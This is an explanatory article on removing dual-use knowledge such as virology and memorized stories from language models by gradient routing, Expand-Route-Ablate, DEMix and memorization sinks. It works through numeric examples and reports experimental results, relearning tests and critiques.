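# Removing capabilities from language models by partitioned training and ablation

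## What it means to give a capability its own weights and delete them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it learns whatever helps predict that writing, including grammar and geography but also how viruses replicate and how intruders get into computer systems. Some of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help both vaccine makers and weapon makers, and a developer may want to release a model that lacks it. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to prepare for that removal during training. They set aside part of the network for the unwanted subject, steer what the model learns about the subject into that part, and delete that part after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its name. The term covers any training method in which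 a text's label determines which weights the text may change.

### The weights and how training changes them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part adds its result to the vector it received.

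Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much the current token should take from each earlier one. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, using a row of hidden units, which many papers call neurons. A hidden unit multiplies the vector by its incoming weights, sums the result to a single number and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The unit then multiplies its outgoing weights by the activation and adds the product to the vector.

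A hidden unit is convenient to reserve because its incoming and outgoing weights belong to it alone, and it contributes nothing when its activation is zero. An attention head also has its own weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some heads and some hidden units in every block for the subject they want to remove. They leave the rest, and by default the embeddings, in general use.

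After the last block, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Researchers average this loss over a body of text, so a low loss on biology articles means the model predicts them well.

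Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. That slope is the gradient, and the step is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over batch after batch of text.

Backpropagation computes a gradient for nearly every weight used in a prediction, and an ordinary transformer uses nearly all of its weights. Training on a text about viruses therefore slightly changes attention heads and hidden units in every block, and training on the next text, about football, changes the same ones. The loss depends only on how good the predictions are, not on where the network stores the knowledge, so nothing in ordinary training keeps virology in one place.

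Studies of finished models fit this picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, and later work on language models describe many hidden units as polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* also reports that units in the first MLP layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that a model often stores more facts than it has hidden units, so one unit must serve several facts, and that a single fact can also be spread across many units.

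*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested how hard it is to remove memorized text from a trained model. The researchers trained small models on simple children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models memorized them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated those instead. They then used two standard techniques to find the hidden units most responsible for the memorized text, and switched those units off. Removing the natural stories damaged the models' general ability more than removing the random strings did, and one of the techniques worked very well on the random strings but struggled with the stories. A model probably memorizes ordinary prose with the same parts of the network that it uses to read and write ordinary prose. A poor search for the right units can't fully explain the difference,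 because the same technique succeeded on the random strings. The paper also proves that gradient descent favors this kind of reuse in a simplified linear network. The experiment only covered individual stories in small models, and a whole field of knowledge might behave differently, though there is no obvious reason it would be easier to separate.

### The aim, and two other ways to pursue it

The forget set is the text containing the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the text on which the model should still perform well. Before training, the developer reserves some weights, called the removable region, for the forget set. The rest are called the shared weights. After training, the developer ablates the removable region by setting its weights to zero or leaving them out, so that they no longer affect the output. If the method works, the loss rises on the forget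 set and barely changes on the retain set.

The loss on the forget set need not rise without limit. A model that had never read any virology would still predict parts of a virology paper fairly well, because the paper is in English and follows the habits of scientific prose. That model is the natural standard, and a developer can produce it by data filtering, which means leaving the forget set out of the training data and training on the rest. Knowledge that never entered the weights cannot be extracted from them. Cloud and colleagues treat filtering as the gold standard for this reason, as do Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. However, a developer who filters has to decide before training what to leave out, and offering several versions, such as one for the public and another for vetted virologists, requires a separate training run for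 each.

Post-hoc unlearning trains a finished model further to remove knowledge it already has. Two such methods serve as comparisons in the experiments. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), as described in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), pushes the model's internal representations of forget text toward random vectors while keeping those of retain text near their original values. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MaxEnt, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible when predicting forget text, giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Both methods take little compute compared with a new training run. But the knowledge they target is already mixed with everything else in the weights, and a model can come to perform badly on a subject without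 having lost what it knew.

In gradient routing, the model reads the forget set, as it does before post-hoc unlearning, but the developer tries to direct the resulting changes to a chosen region of the network. Turner, who supervised the work by Cloud and colleagues, said in his short talk *Gradient Routing* (2024), "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." One training run then yields two models, one with the removable region and one without it. The drawback is that the developer must choose the region before training begins.

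### Four hidden units, one of them reserved

In a small example, an MLP has four hidden units, and unit 4 is reserved for the capability to be removed. The MLP's input and output are each a single number, so every unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight. The two weights of unit 4 form the removable region, and the other six weights are shared. The output y determines the probabilities of two possible next words, the first of which has probability 1/(1 + e^−y). An output of 0 gives each word a probability of 0.5, and a higher output makes the first word more likely.

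Suppose the model now trains on a text from the forget set for which the first word is the right one. All four units have an activation of 1 on this text, and their outgoing weights are still 0. The output is therefore 0, the right word has a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The gradient for each outgoing weight is −0.5. With a learning rate of 1 (far larger than in practice), an ordinary training step raises all four weights to 0.5, which raises the output to 2 and the probability of the right word to 0.88. If the developer then deletes unit 4, the output falls only to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82, because units 1 to 3 still hold most of what the model learned from the text.

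Under gradient routing the forget text may change only unit 4. Its outgoing weight rises to 0.5 and the other three stay at 0, so the output is 0.5 and the probability of the right word is 0.62. Ablation brings the output back to 0 and the probability to 0.5, exactly where they stood before the model met the text. The figures also show a cost on the other side: one unit learned less from this step than four would have. (The incoming weights do not move in this first step, because the outgoing weights start at zero. In later steps they would, and on a forget text only the incoming weight of unit 4 would do so.)

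A full set of rules has to cover retain texts as well, and texts that nobody has sorted with confidence. In the version by Shilov and colleagues, applied to the four units, the rules are these:

| Kind of text | Units that take part in the prediction | Weights that the step may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Unit 4 only |
| Labeled as retain | 1, 2 and 3, with unit 4 at zero | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
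| Unlabeled | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | All four units |

Unit 4 is switched off during training on retain texts so that the other three units learn to work without it. Otherwise they could come to rely on it, and deleting it would then hurt the model on texts unrelated to the forget set. On unlabeled text, the model takes an ordinary, unrestricted training step.

Ablation sets the two weights of unit 4 to zero. In a real model, the developer does the same to the reserved hidden units and heads in every block that has them. Other methods have different rules for which weights a forget text can change. Roland and colleagues, for instance, let it change the shared weights too, with a probability they choose in advance.

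### Why the labels matter

Developers must know which texts belong to the forget set before they can use this method. A modern training corpus is too large for people to read, so they rely on keyword lists, rules of thumb and small classifiers, which miss some relevant texts and mark some irrelevant ones. Precision is the share of marked texts that belong to the subject, and recall is the share of the subject's texts that the classifier finds. Raising one usually lowers the other. For example, a classifier for hazardous biology in the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance* had 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of the texts it marked did not belong to the subject.

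When a classifier wrongly marks a text for removal, the model loses general knowledge. Filtering discards the text, and gradient routing sends it to the removable region, where ablation deletes whatever the model learned from it alone. Missing a text that should be removed is the more serious error if the aim is safety. Suppose a forget set holds 100 million tokens and the classifier finds 98% of them. The model then trains on the remaining two million as ordinary text. Much of this material would be hard to catch even with a better classifier, because it can appear in texts on other subjects, such as a city history with three good paragraphs on how a plague spread. Shilov and colleagues also argue that larger models learn more from each example, so the same number of missed tokens could matter more as models grow.

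In the four-unit MLP, a forget text that the labels miss gets the ordinary training step, and after ablation the right word keeps its probability of 0.82. Gradient routing therefore seems no better than filtering, and a developer whose labels are good enough to route the forget set could use the same labels to filter it out. Cloud and colleagues answer that routing can benefit from absorption, in which unlabeled forget data tends to be learned in the removable region once labeled data has specialized it. Experiments have to show whether this happens and how strongly. If it does not, the remaining advantage of routing over filtering is that one run produces more than one model.

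### Compute ratio and compute penalty

The same gap in loss can represent a little training or a lot, because loss falls quickly early in training and each later reduction takes far more compute. Two of the main studies therefore convert a loss into the amount of training that a normal model, trained on all the data without any partition, would need to reach it. The compute ratio is that amount as a fraction of the normal model's whole training, and the compute penalty is one minus the ratio. If a model ends with a loss on biology that the normal model reached 60% of the way through its training, its compute ratio on biology is 0.6 and its compute penalty is 40%.

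A developer wants a ratio near 1 on the retain set, which means a penalty near zero. The ratio on the forget set should be low, but it will seldom reach zero because general language skill helps on every subject. The ratio can also exceed 1, which makes the penalty negative. This can happen with filtering, when the compute that would have gone to the forget set goes to more retain text instead.

The studies compute the figure in different ways. Roland and colleagues use the normal model's own learning curve. They measure its loss about a hundred times in the course of one run, fit a smooth curve to the measurements, and read off the training step at which the curve passes the loss in question. Shilov and colleagues train four normal models of different sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters (another word for weights), with the amount of text in proportion to the size. Through the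 four final losses they fit a scaling law, a formula that links loss to computing:

loss = α × C^(−β),

where C is the computing spent on training and α and β come from the fit. Turned around, the formula gives the computing that corresponds to any loss. If β were 0.1, a loss 5% above that of the normal model would correspond to (1/1.05)^10 of its computing, or about 0.61. A gap that looks slight on the loss scale would thus be a penalty of 39%.

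A value of 0.6 means slightly different things under the two procedures. It refers to a full-sized model partway through training on a learning curve, and to a smaller model that has finished a shorter run on a scaling law. These two models may have different losses, so figures can be compared directly within a study but only roughly across the two. Both procedures also start from the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text about a subject. Neither figure directly measures how well the model could help someone carry out a task in that subject.

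## Gradient routing and the first removals

Cloud and colleagues posted their paper on gradient routing in October 2024 and revised it at the end of November. They tried to remove stories about trees from a very small language model and virology from a larger one. The two versions of the paper measure the first removal differently, and it looks less robust under the revised measure.

### Masks on the backward pass

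Backpropagation works backward from the loss. To find the gradient for any quantity in the network, such as the activation of a hidden unit, it adds up the effects on everything the quantity feeds into. Cloud and colleagues put an extra factor m on each of these connections:

routed gradient at v = sum, over every u that v feeds, of m(v,u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v

Here ∂u/∂v is the rate at which u changes with v. If every m is 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation. A factor of 0 blocks the learning signal on that connection, and a fraction weakens it. A negative factor reverses the signal, so the weights behind the connection move in the direction that worsens the prediction. A full set of factors is called a mask, and the developer supplies different masks for different texts, or for different tokens within a text.

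Storing a factor for every connection and every text would take far too much memory. In practice the researchers masked only the activations in a few layers and picked the mask by the label of the data. For an activation a with factor m, the program passes the following to the next layer:

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The term stop(a) has the same value as a, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. If a is 2 and m is 0.25, the next layer receives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the same as it would without a mask. During backpropagation, only the first term carries a gradient, so a gradient of −0.4 becomes −0.1. The mask therefore changes how the model learns without changing its predictions or loss. Masking adds one multiplication per masked activation, which is negligible next to the rest of the training.

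### Expand, Route, Ablate

The researchers used these masks to build a removal procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. Expand adds new hidden units, with random weights, to the MLPs of some layers. These units are the removable region. Route trains the whole model from scratch on all the text, but on labeled forget text a mask weakens or reverses the learning of the original units in those layers. Ablate deletes the added units and then trains the model very briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

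The model in the main experiment had 28 million parameters and eight layers, and the researchers added 64 hidden units to the MLP in each of the first five layers. They chose MLPs partly because earlier work had located factual knowledge in MLPs. They had also tried attention heads, but ablating the heads badly hurt the model's performance on the retain set.

For a token t in a labeled forget story, the mask has a factor of 1 for each of the 64 added units and a factor m_t for each original unit in the same layer. The factor depends on how strongly the token is tied to the forget set:

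m_t = w_t − 0.75 × (1 − w_t)

The weight w_t lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for tokens that are also common in retain stories. The forget set here consists of stories that mention trees or forests, and the researchers list these values of w_t, from which the last column follows:

| Token | Per 10,000 tokens in forget stories | Per 10,000 tokens in retain stories | w_t | m_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
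| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.000 | −0.75 |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.585 | 0.27 |
| flew | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.810 | 0.67 |
| water | 5.2 | 8.3 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

The original units receive a reversed gradient at three quarters of its normal strength on the word "tree", while the added units learn normally. On "water", the original units learn almost as they would in any other story. Without this variation between words, the shared weights could not learn ordinary words from a fifth of the corpus.

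The partition is looser than in the example with four hidden units, where a forget text could change no weight outside unit 4. A mask on an activation scales the gradient for the unit's incoming weights and the gradient that passes back through the unit to earlier layers. It does not scale the gradient for the unit's outgoing weights, because that gradient depends on the activation's value, which the mask does not change. The last three layers have no mask. Forget text therefore still trains many of the shared weights, and only an experiment can show how much of the knowledge ends up in them.

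All units, including the added ones, help predict retain text and learn from it, so the shared weights can come to depend on units that the developer intends to delete. The repair step is meant to correct this co-adaptation. The researchers drew 64 retain stories at random, trained on those alone, and kept the weights from the step with the lowest loss, usually one of the first two.

### Removing stories about trees

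The training data was a version of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Each model trained for one pass over 400,000 of them. The forget set was every story that contained "tree", "forest" or "woodland", in the singular or plural, about 20% of the data. The rest was the retain set. This target is convenient for a first test because a keyword search labels it perfectly, and the researchers can then hide some of the labels to test the effect of missing ones. It is also odd, because a story that mentions a tree only once counts entirely as forget data.

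In the first version of the paper, Cloud and colleagues reported losses for the fully labeled case, averaged over 60 runs. Loss on forget stories was 1.47 for an ordinary model and 1.91 after Expand, Route, Ablate, so the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right next token fell from about 23% to about 15%. Loss on retain stories rose from 1.59 to 1.67, which lowered that probability from about 20% to 19%. The researchers attribute part of this increase to the size of the forget set, and found a negligible increase when forget stories made up no more than 5% of the training data.

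Deleting 320 hidden units might hurt any model, so the experiment included a control with the same added units, ablation and repair, but no routing. Ablation had hardly any effect on the control, so the rise in the routed model's forget loss comes from the routing.

A higher loss straight after ablation is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a little further training might restore it. In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the ablated model on 4, 16 or 64 forget stories for up to 40 steps, and did the same to a filtered model and to an ordinary model treated with the post-hoc method RMU. The first version of the paper reports that the ablated model was almost as hard to retrain as the filtered one, whereas less than one batch of forget stories undid RMU.

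In the revised version, Cloud and colleagues instead measured how much higher each model's forget loss was after removal and retraining on 64 forget stories than before removal. With complete labels, data filtering did best on this measure, and Expand, Route, Ablate only matched RMU. The routed model still ended with a higher forget loss than the RMU model, but it had also started with a higher one, so some of the apparently durable removal was due to the model being worse at predicting stories in general. Applying RMU to the routed and ablated model worked better than either method alone.

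The revised measure seems fairer, and it weakens the case for routing when labels are complete. The comparison with post-hoc methods is also narrow. A commenter on the researchers' forum post objected that RMU is easier to reverse than methods that directly raise the loss on forget text, and that some unlearning methods are built for incomplete labels and would make a harder test. Cloud and colleagues replied that they had included RMU to represent methods that do not aim at this kind of robust removal. They also suspected that no method applied after training could remove a capability that training had strongly reinforced, but agreed that there was not yet enough evidence.

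The models' samples differ in a way that their losses don't show. The researchers trained larger-scale versions on 1.6 million stories and gave each the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree." The filtered model continued in fluent sentences but seemed to lack the concept of an oak tree. In one of its stories, the tree is shiny, is named Bob and goes to a store for thread. The routed and ablated model kept some of the setting, with birds and squirrels on a branch, but its grammar broke down ("So one day it got a yummy"). On an opening about a girl named Lily, the same model was mostly coherent, with occasional broken phrases.

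### What happens when labels are missing

A developer with complete labels could simply filter the data, so the more important runs are those in which the researchers labeled only a random part of the forget set. They treated every unlabeled forget story as a retain story. At 60% labeling, for example, both the filtered model and the routed model trained on about 32,000 stories about trees as ordinary text.

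In these runs, Expand, Route, Ablate did better than data filtering at every share of labels below 100%, both directly after removal and after retraining on 64 forget stories. The margin was small where the paper reports figures. At 60% labeling, Cloud and colleagues measured a retrained forget loss of 1.53 ± 0.02 for the routed model and 1.49 ± 0.02 for the filtered one, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model with nothing removed. After retraining, both models therefore predicted tree stories almost as well as the ordinary model.

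General damage could explain even that margin. Loss on retain stories was 0.08 higher with all labels in use, and the researchers say this increase is proportional to the amount of routed data. At 60% it would be around 0.05, about as large as the advantage on forget stories. The revised measure removes some of this damage by subtracting the loss before ablation, and the routed model still does better. But it does not subtract any general damage caused by the ablation itself. The result is evidence that routing catches some of the unlabeled stories, but only weak evidence of how many.

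The researchers' explanation is absorption, which they propose works as follows. Training on labeled forget text builds useful features in the removable region. Those features are also active on unlabeled text about the same subject and help to predict it. This leaves little prediction error, so training does little to make the shared weights learn the same thing again.

Suppose that, in the model with four hidden units, labeled forget texts have raised the outgoing weight of unit 4 to 3, while those of units 1 to 3 are still 0. The model then takes an ordinary step, with a learning rate of 1, on an unlabeled text about the same subject, and all four units have an activation of 1. The output is 3, so the right word already has a probability of 0.95 and the gradient for each outgoing weight is only about −0.05. The weights of units 1 to 3 therefore rise by about 0.05 each. After unit 4 is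 ablated, the output is 0.14 and the right word has a probability of 0.54. If the developer had discarded the labeled texts instead, units 1 to 3 would have learned from the unlabeled text at full strength, and the probability would be 0.82, as in the earlier example.

The example assumes that unit 4 responds as strongly to the unlabeled text as to the labeled texts. This is reasonable in the tree experiment because the researchers hid labels at random, so the unlabeled stories were just like the labeled ones. A real classifier tends to miss the texts that look least like its examples, and a removable region trained on typical texts may respond weakly to those. Hiding labels at random is therefore an easier test of absorption than using a real classifier's labels.

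### Why DEMix cannot absorb unlabeled text

The fourth method in the comparison was DEMix, a 2021 design that also gives each subject its own weights. In the researchers' version, every layer has two complete MLPs, called experts, instead of one. Stories labeled as forget data go only through the forget expert, and all other stories go only through the retain expert. The two experts share the same attention weights. After training, the developer deletes the forget expert and uses the retain expert for all text.

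DEMix separates the computation as well as the learning. Gradient routing uses all units on every text and restricts only which of them learn from it, but DEMix switches off the forget expert when the model processes an unlabeled forget story. What the forget expert has learned about trees then cannot reduce the error on that story, so the retain expert has to learn about trees too. In the four-unit example, unit 4 would be off for the unlabeled text, and units 1 to 3 would receive the full gradient of −0.5.

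The measurements fit this account. Deleting the forget expert raised the loss on forget stories when all stories were labeled, but lowered it when any labels were missing. In the latter case, the forget expert was trained only on the labeled forget stories, while the retain expert was trained on four times as many retain stories and the unlabeled forget stories, which made it better even on stories about trees.

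The failure of DEMix shows that setting weights aside for a subject is not enough when labels are incomplete. It doesn't prove that absorption explains the success of routing, since the two methods differ in other ways. For example, DEMix gives each expert less data, which the researchers cite as a second handicap.

Cloud and colleagues also looked for absorption with a much narrower label. They trained a model with 303 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and routed a single token, " California", to one number in the vector that passes between the layers. After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights lined up with that number. " California" came first, followed by other spellings and then by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, none of which they had routed. Shifting the number by a fixed amount while the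 model wrote made it write about California in four of five published samples. (The fifth is about the nervous system.)

This shows that routing one token can organize related tokens around it. But tokens with related meanings tend to have similar output weights in any language model, so some of the ranking would be expected once " California" had its fixed place. The experiment did not include an ablation, so it doesn't show how much knowledge of California one would have removed.

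### Twenty tokens for virology

To target a capability closer to an actual hazard, the researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They added roughly half of the WMDP-bio forget set, a collection of biology texts made for unlearning research, to ensure that the training data covered virology. They routed 20 tokens wherever these occurred, without labeling any documents. The tokens included " virus", " influenza", " vaccine", "RNA" and "PCR", as well as general ones such as " cell" and " gene".

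The removable region was the first 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. The factor for the other units in those layers was −0.00000005, which effectively switched off their learning on the 20 tokens. After training, the researchers ablated the region and then fine-tuned the model on FineWeb-Edu for 32 steps (about four million tokens) without letting the ablated units recover. To test relearning, they trained the model for 20 steps on two texts from the WMDP-bio forget set and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other texts from that set.

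| Text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After fine-tuning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The last column gives the main result. At the end of the procedure, the loss was 0.182 higher than before ablation on the WMDP-bio texts and 0.032 higher on general web text. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell by about 17% for virology and 3% for general web text.

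The middle column shows that, directly after ablation, the model had lost more on general text than on virology. The shared weights had come to rely heavily on the deleted units for text unrelated to viruses, as the rules for retain text allow. The loss became selective only after the repair, when general ability recovered almost completely and virology did not.

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the repair and the relearning test were not comparable. The general fine-tuning used varied text, while the virology retraining repeated the same two examples for 20 steps. Virology might have lagged behind only because the model had less to relearn it from. Cloud and colleagues accepted the criticism and ran the test again, this time retraining the ablated model on its original mix of training data, which included WMDP-bio texts. They repeated this 12 times with different data. The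 loss on FineWeb-Edu returned almost to its value before ablation, while the loss on the WMDP-bio texts stayed about 0.1 above its pre-ablation value.

So the effect remained in a fairer test, at a little over half its first size, but it is still uncertain how much of it comes from the routing. Technical text about viruses is a small part of the training mix, so the model might recover its performance on that text more slowly after any damage to its early layers, with or without routing. The tree experiment controlled for such effects with a model that had the same ablation but no routing. For virology, the researchers compared the model only with its own state before ablation and did not train a filtered model of the same size.

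### Whether ablation only suppressed the routed words

The 20 routed tokens are frequent in virology texts, and the original units in the masked layers barely learned to produce them. Ablation might therefore have made the model less likely to write "virus" or "vaccine" without removing its knowledge of viruses. The loss on the WMDP-bio texts would still rise, because the model would predict those words poorly.

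The researchers tested this by averaging the loss over all tokens except those 20. The increase was 0.171 instead of 0.182, still more than five times the increase on general text. Very little of the effect came from the routed words, and the model had become worse at predicting the text around them.

The worry is greater in the tree experiment, because the negative factor on "tree" trains the original units against the word. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the added units might raise the probability of "tree" while the original units lower it. Removing the added units would then leave only the lowering effect, and the loss would jump even though no knowledge had moved into them. If this fully explained the jump, the ablated model should do worst on the routed tokens. But compared with a model trained only on retain stories, the ablated model did better on routed tokens and worse on the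 other tokens of forget stories. The researchers call these measurements preliminary and say that how routing shapes learning remains an open question.

Both tests count against the simplest version of the worry, but they do not settle whether knowledge has left the weights. Words close to the routed ones, such as "viral", were not among the 20 tokens, and ablation could have suppressed them too. The ablated model also does worse than a filtered one on ordinary words in forget stories. A failure to learn about trees would not explain this, so something else has disrupted its prediction of those words, which fits the broken sentences in the samples.

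### Cost, tuning and the choice of what to route

Cloud and colleagues thought the approach was most likely to fail because of the harm to general performance. The tree model did worse on the retain set even after careful tuning, and they took this as a sign of a flaw in how they had applied routing to unlearning. Some of the loss may be unavoidable because some capabilities are entangled, meaning that they rely on the same computations. For example, much of what a model needs to understand how a virus causes disease is also needed for ordinary medicine, so any method that removes one capability is likely to harm the other. The researchers hoped that routing would at least offer a better tradeoff between removing one and preserving the other.

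The results also depended heavily on the settings. The developer has to choose which tokens to route, how many units to reserve and in which layers, how far to reduce or reverse the learning of the other units, and how strongly to penalize large activations. The developer can discover a poor choice only after a full training run. Repeating runs is practical with 28 million parameters, but the researchers thought it might be too expensive for larger models.

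In the language-model experiments, the researchers chose each token to route without considering its context, so " cell" went to the virology region whether the text was about biology, a prison or a battery. They were surprised that such a crude rule worked as well as it did. They expected some subjects to need labels for whole passages, and they had no general way to find the data that would localize a broad capability.

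The same paper also used gradient routing to separate the internal representations of image models by image class. It used the method to train a reinforcement-learning agent whose tendency to seek out unwanted grid squares could be switched off, even when few episodes had labels.

In the forum discussion, one of the researchers said the idea was sound but they did not have the method "quite right yet". The researcher guessed there was a 40% chance that a modest change of configuration would make it more stable and less costly, and saw no point in scaling it up without such an improvement. The team had tried and failed to fine-tune a finished model with Expand, Route, Ablate. They had more hope for masking the gradients of individual weights instead of the activations, which would leave the signal to earlier layers intact, and in a later reply they reported that this performed much better.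 The methods that followed changed the masking in this and other ways.

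## Neurons reserved for single texts and single sources

Cloud and colleagues limited which units forget text could train, but they let retain text train every unit, including the ones they meant to delete. In July 2025, Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter rule that also kept retain text from training the reserved units. The model learned more slowly, and deleting the reserved units still hurt its performance. They therefore abandoned strict separation and proposed a design in which most of each MLP learns from every text.

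Ghosal and colleagues also had a narrower target. A model trained on the same text many times can learn to reproduce it word for word, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. They wanted to remove the memorized wording and keep whatever general knowledge the model had gained from the text.

### Strict separation and its two costs

The researchers tested the strict rule on the children's stories described earlier, using the 100 repeated stories and 20,000 that appeared once, about 16 million tokens in all. The model had about 344 million parameters. In every MLP, they reserved some hidden units for the repeated stories and left the rest as general units. Within the MLPs, repeated stories could change only the reserved units' weights, and all other stories could change only the general units' weights.

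The first drawback appeared before any deletion. Validation loss, the loss on stories kept out of training, fell more slowly than in ordinary training and ended significantly higher. This is partly because the 100 repeated stories, at 128 readings each, made up 12,800 of the 32,800 story readings, so the general units missed 39% of the training. Those stories are ordinary prose, and a model can learn grammar from them as well as from any others. An ordinary model did better on new stories when its training data included them. If the forget set were only a few percent of the corpus, the general units would miss far less, so the drawback would probably be smaller when removing a small subject.

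Deleting the reserved units then raised the validation loss further, and the increase grew as training went on. This result is more puzzling, because only the 100 repeated stories had ever changed those units. Deleting them should have removed only the model's memory of those stories.

### How the general units come to depend on the reserved ones

The explanation is co-adaptation, which the repair step in Expand, Route, Ablate was meant to correct. The reserved units were active for every story, so the general units learned to produce the right answer together with them.

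Take a network with one general unit and one reserved unit, both with an activation of 1 on every text. A repeated story has already left the reserved unit with an outgoing weight of 1. The network now trains on ordinary texts for which the right output is 3, and only the general unit may learn from them. Since the reserved unit already supplies 1, the general unit's weight moves toward 2. Without the repeated story, it would have moved toward 3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a squared-error loss, the weights develop as follows:

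| Steps on ordinary text | General weight with the repeated story | General weight without it | Gap after deletion | Minimum gap by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.95 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 2.98 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

After 50 steps, the full network's output is 2.99, which is almost exactly right. Deleting the reserved unit lowers the output to 1.99, although training on the ordinary texts never changed that unit's weight.

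The last column comes from a theorem that Ghosal and colleagues prove for a two-layer linear network, which is a network whose hidden units apply no function to their sums. Only the second layer learns. One part of it learns from the memorized text alone and the other part from everything else. The theorem compares f_d, the network after deletion of the memorization units, with f̂, a network that trained on the same data in the same order but never saw the memorized text:

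‖f_d(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≥ N × γ × (1 − γ)^N × c² × ‖x‖

The left side is the distance between the two networks' outputs on an input x. N is the number of training steps since the memorization units last changed, γ is the learning rate, and c is the smallest overlap (inner product) between any two texts' vectors. The theorem assumes c is above zero. The overlap matters because if a memorization unit contributed nothing on other texts, the general units would have nothing to adjust to.

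The full inequality is weaker than the paper's informal version, in which the gap is at least a constant times N and the damage seems to grow without limit. The right side of the inequality grows only until N is about 1/γ and then shrinks toward zero, so it guarantees almost nothing for long training. In the example above, the true gap keeps growing but levels off at 1, the whole contribution of the deleted unit. The theorem does prove that masking gradients alone can leave the network dependent on the deleted units. Shilov and colleagues later addressed this part of the objection by switching off the removable region whenever the model trains on labeled retain data.

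### A fixed set of sinks for each text

Ghosal and colleagues chose a different remedy, which they call memorization sinks. They divide the hidden units of every MLP into shared units, which are on for all texts, and a pool of sinks. A random number generator seeded with each text's identifier picks the sinks that are on for that text, so the same text gets the same sinks every time it appears. The other sinks are set to zero, so they neither affect the prediction nor learn from the text. The shared units learn from every text, repeated or not. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool of sinks.

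In the small experiment, an MLP had 4,096 hidden units. About 2,870 were shared and 1,230 were sinks, and each text switched on 30% of the sinks, or roughly 370. Two texts had about 110 sinks in common. Complete separation would require every text to have its own set of units, so the network would have to grow with the corpus. The random subsets approximate this separation with a fixed number of units.

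Because any one sink is off for most texts, the shared units have little opportunity to depend on it. Every text gets sinks, so nobody has to decide which texts are private, hazardous or even repeated. In the larger experiments, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from the document's tokens, so exact copies automatically received the same one. A copy with one changed word would normally get a different hash and different sinks. Real corpora contain many near-copies, and the researchers say that grouping duplicates needs further work.

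### Why memorized detail collects in the sinks

These rules don't stop the shared units from memorizing a repeated story, since those units learn from it every time it appears in training. The researchers base their argument for the design on how networks forget.

Nearly every training step reinforces knowledge that helps on many texts, such as grammar, but the exact wording of one story helps only on that story. Training on other texts disturbs the weights that store this wording, so an ordinary network partly forgets it after each appearance of the story and relearns it at the next. Over many rounds, the memory spreads through the network. A sink is trained on fewer other texts, so it forgets less between appearances.

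Suppose that each reading of a story adds 1 to the score that active units give its correct next word, and each reading of another text subtracts 0.008. Inactive units do not change. The story appears 100 times among 10,000 readings of other texts. The shared units, which are always active, gain 100 and lose 80, leaving 20. Sinks that are active for the story and for 30% of the other texts also gain 100 but lose only 24, leaving 76. If they were active for 70% of the other texts, they would keep 44.

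Ghosal and colleagues derive two bounds of this form for a simplified MLP layer. In the version below, k is the number of times the story appears, N is the total number of steps, ρ is the share of other texts for which the sinks are on, and ε measures how similar the units' activations are on the story and on other texts. The model gives every token a probability between c_min and c_max.

score held by shared units ≤ γ × [k × (1 − c_min) − (N − k) × ε × c_min]

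score held by sinks ≥ γ × [k × (1 − c_max) − (N − k) × ρ × ε × c_max]

In both lines, the first term represents learning and the second represents forgetting, and ρ appears only in the sinks' forgetting term. The bounds guarantee that the sinks hold more of the memory only if ρ is below roughly c_min/c_max. In a real language model, some tokens are thousands of times more probable than others, so the guarantee would require ρ to be far below the 30% that worked in practice. The paper also defines ε as the smallest similarity to any other text, but the second bound would need the largest. The derivation is best read as explaining the direction of the effect.

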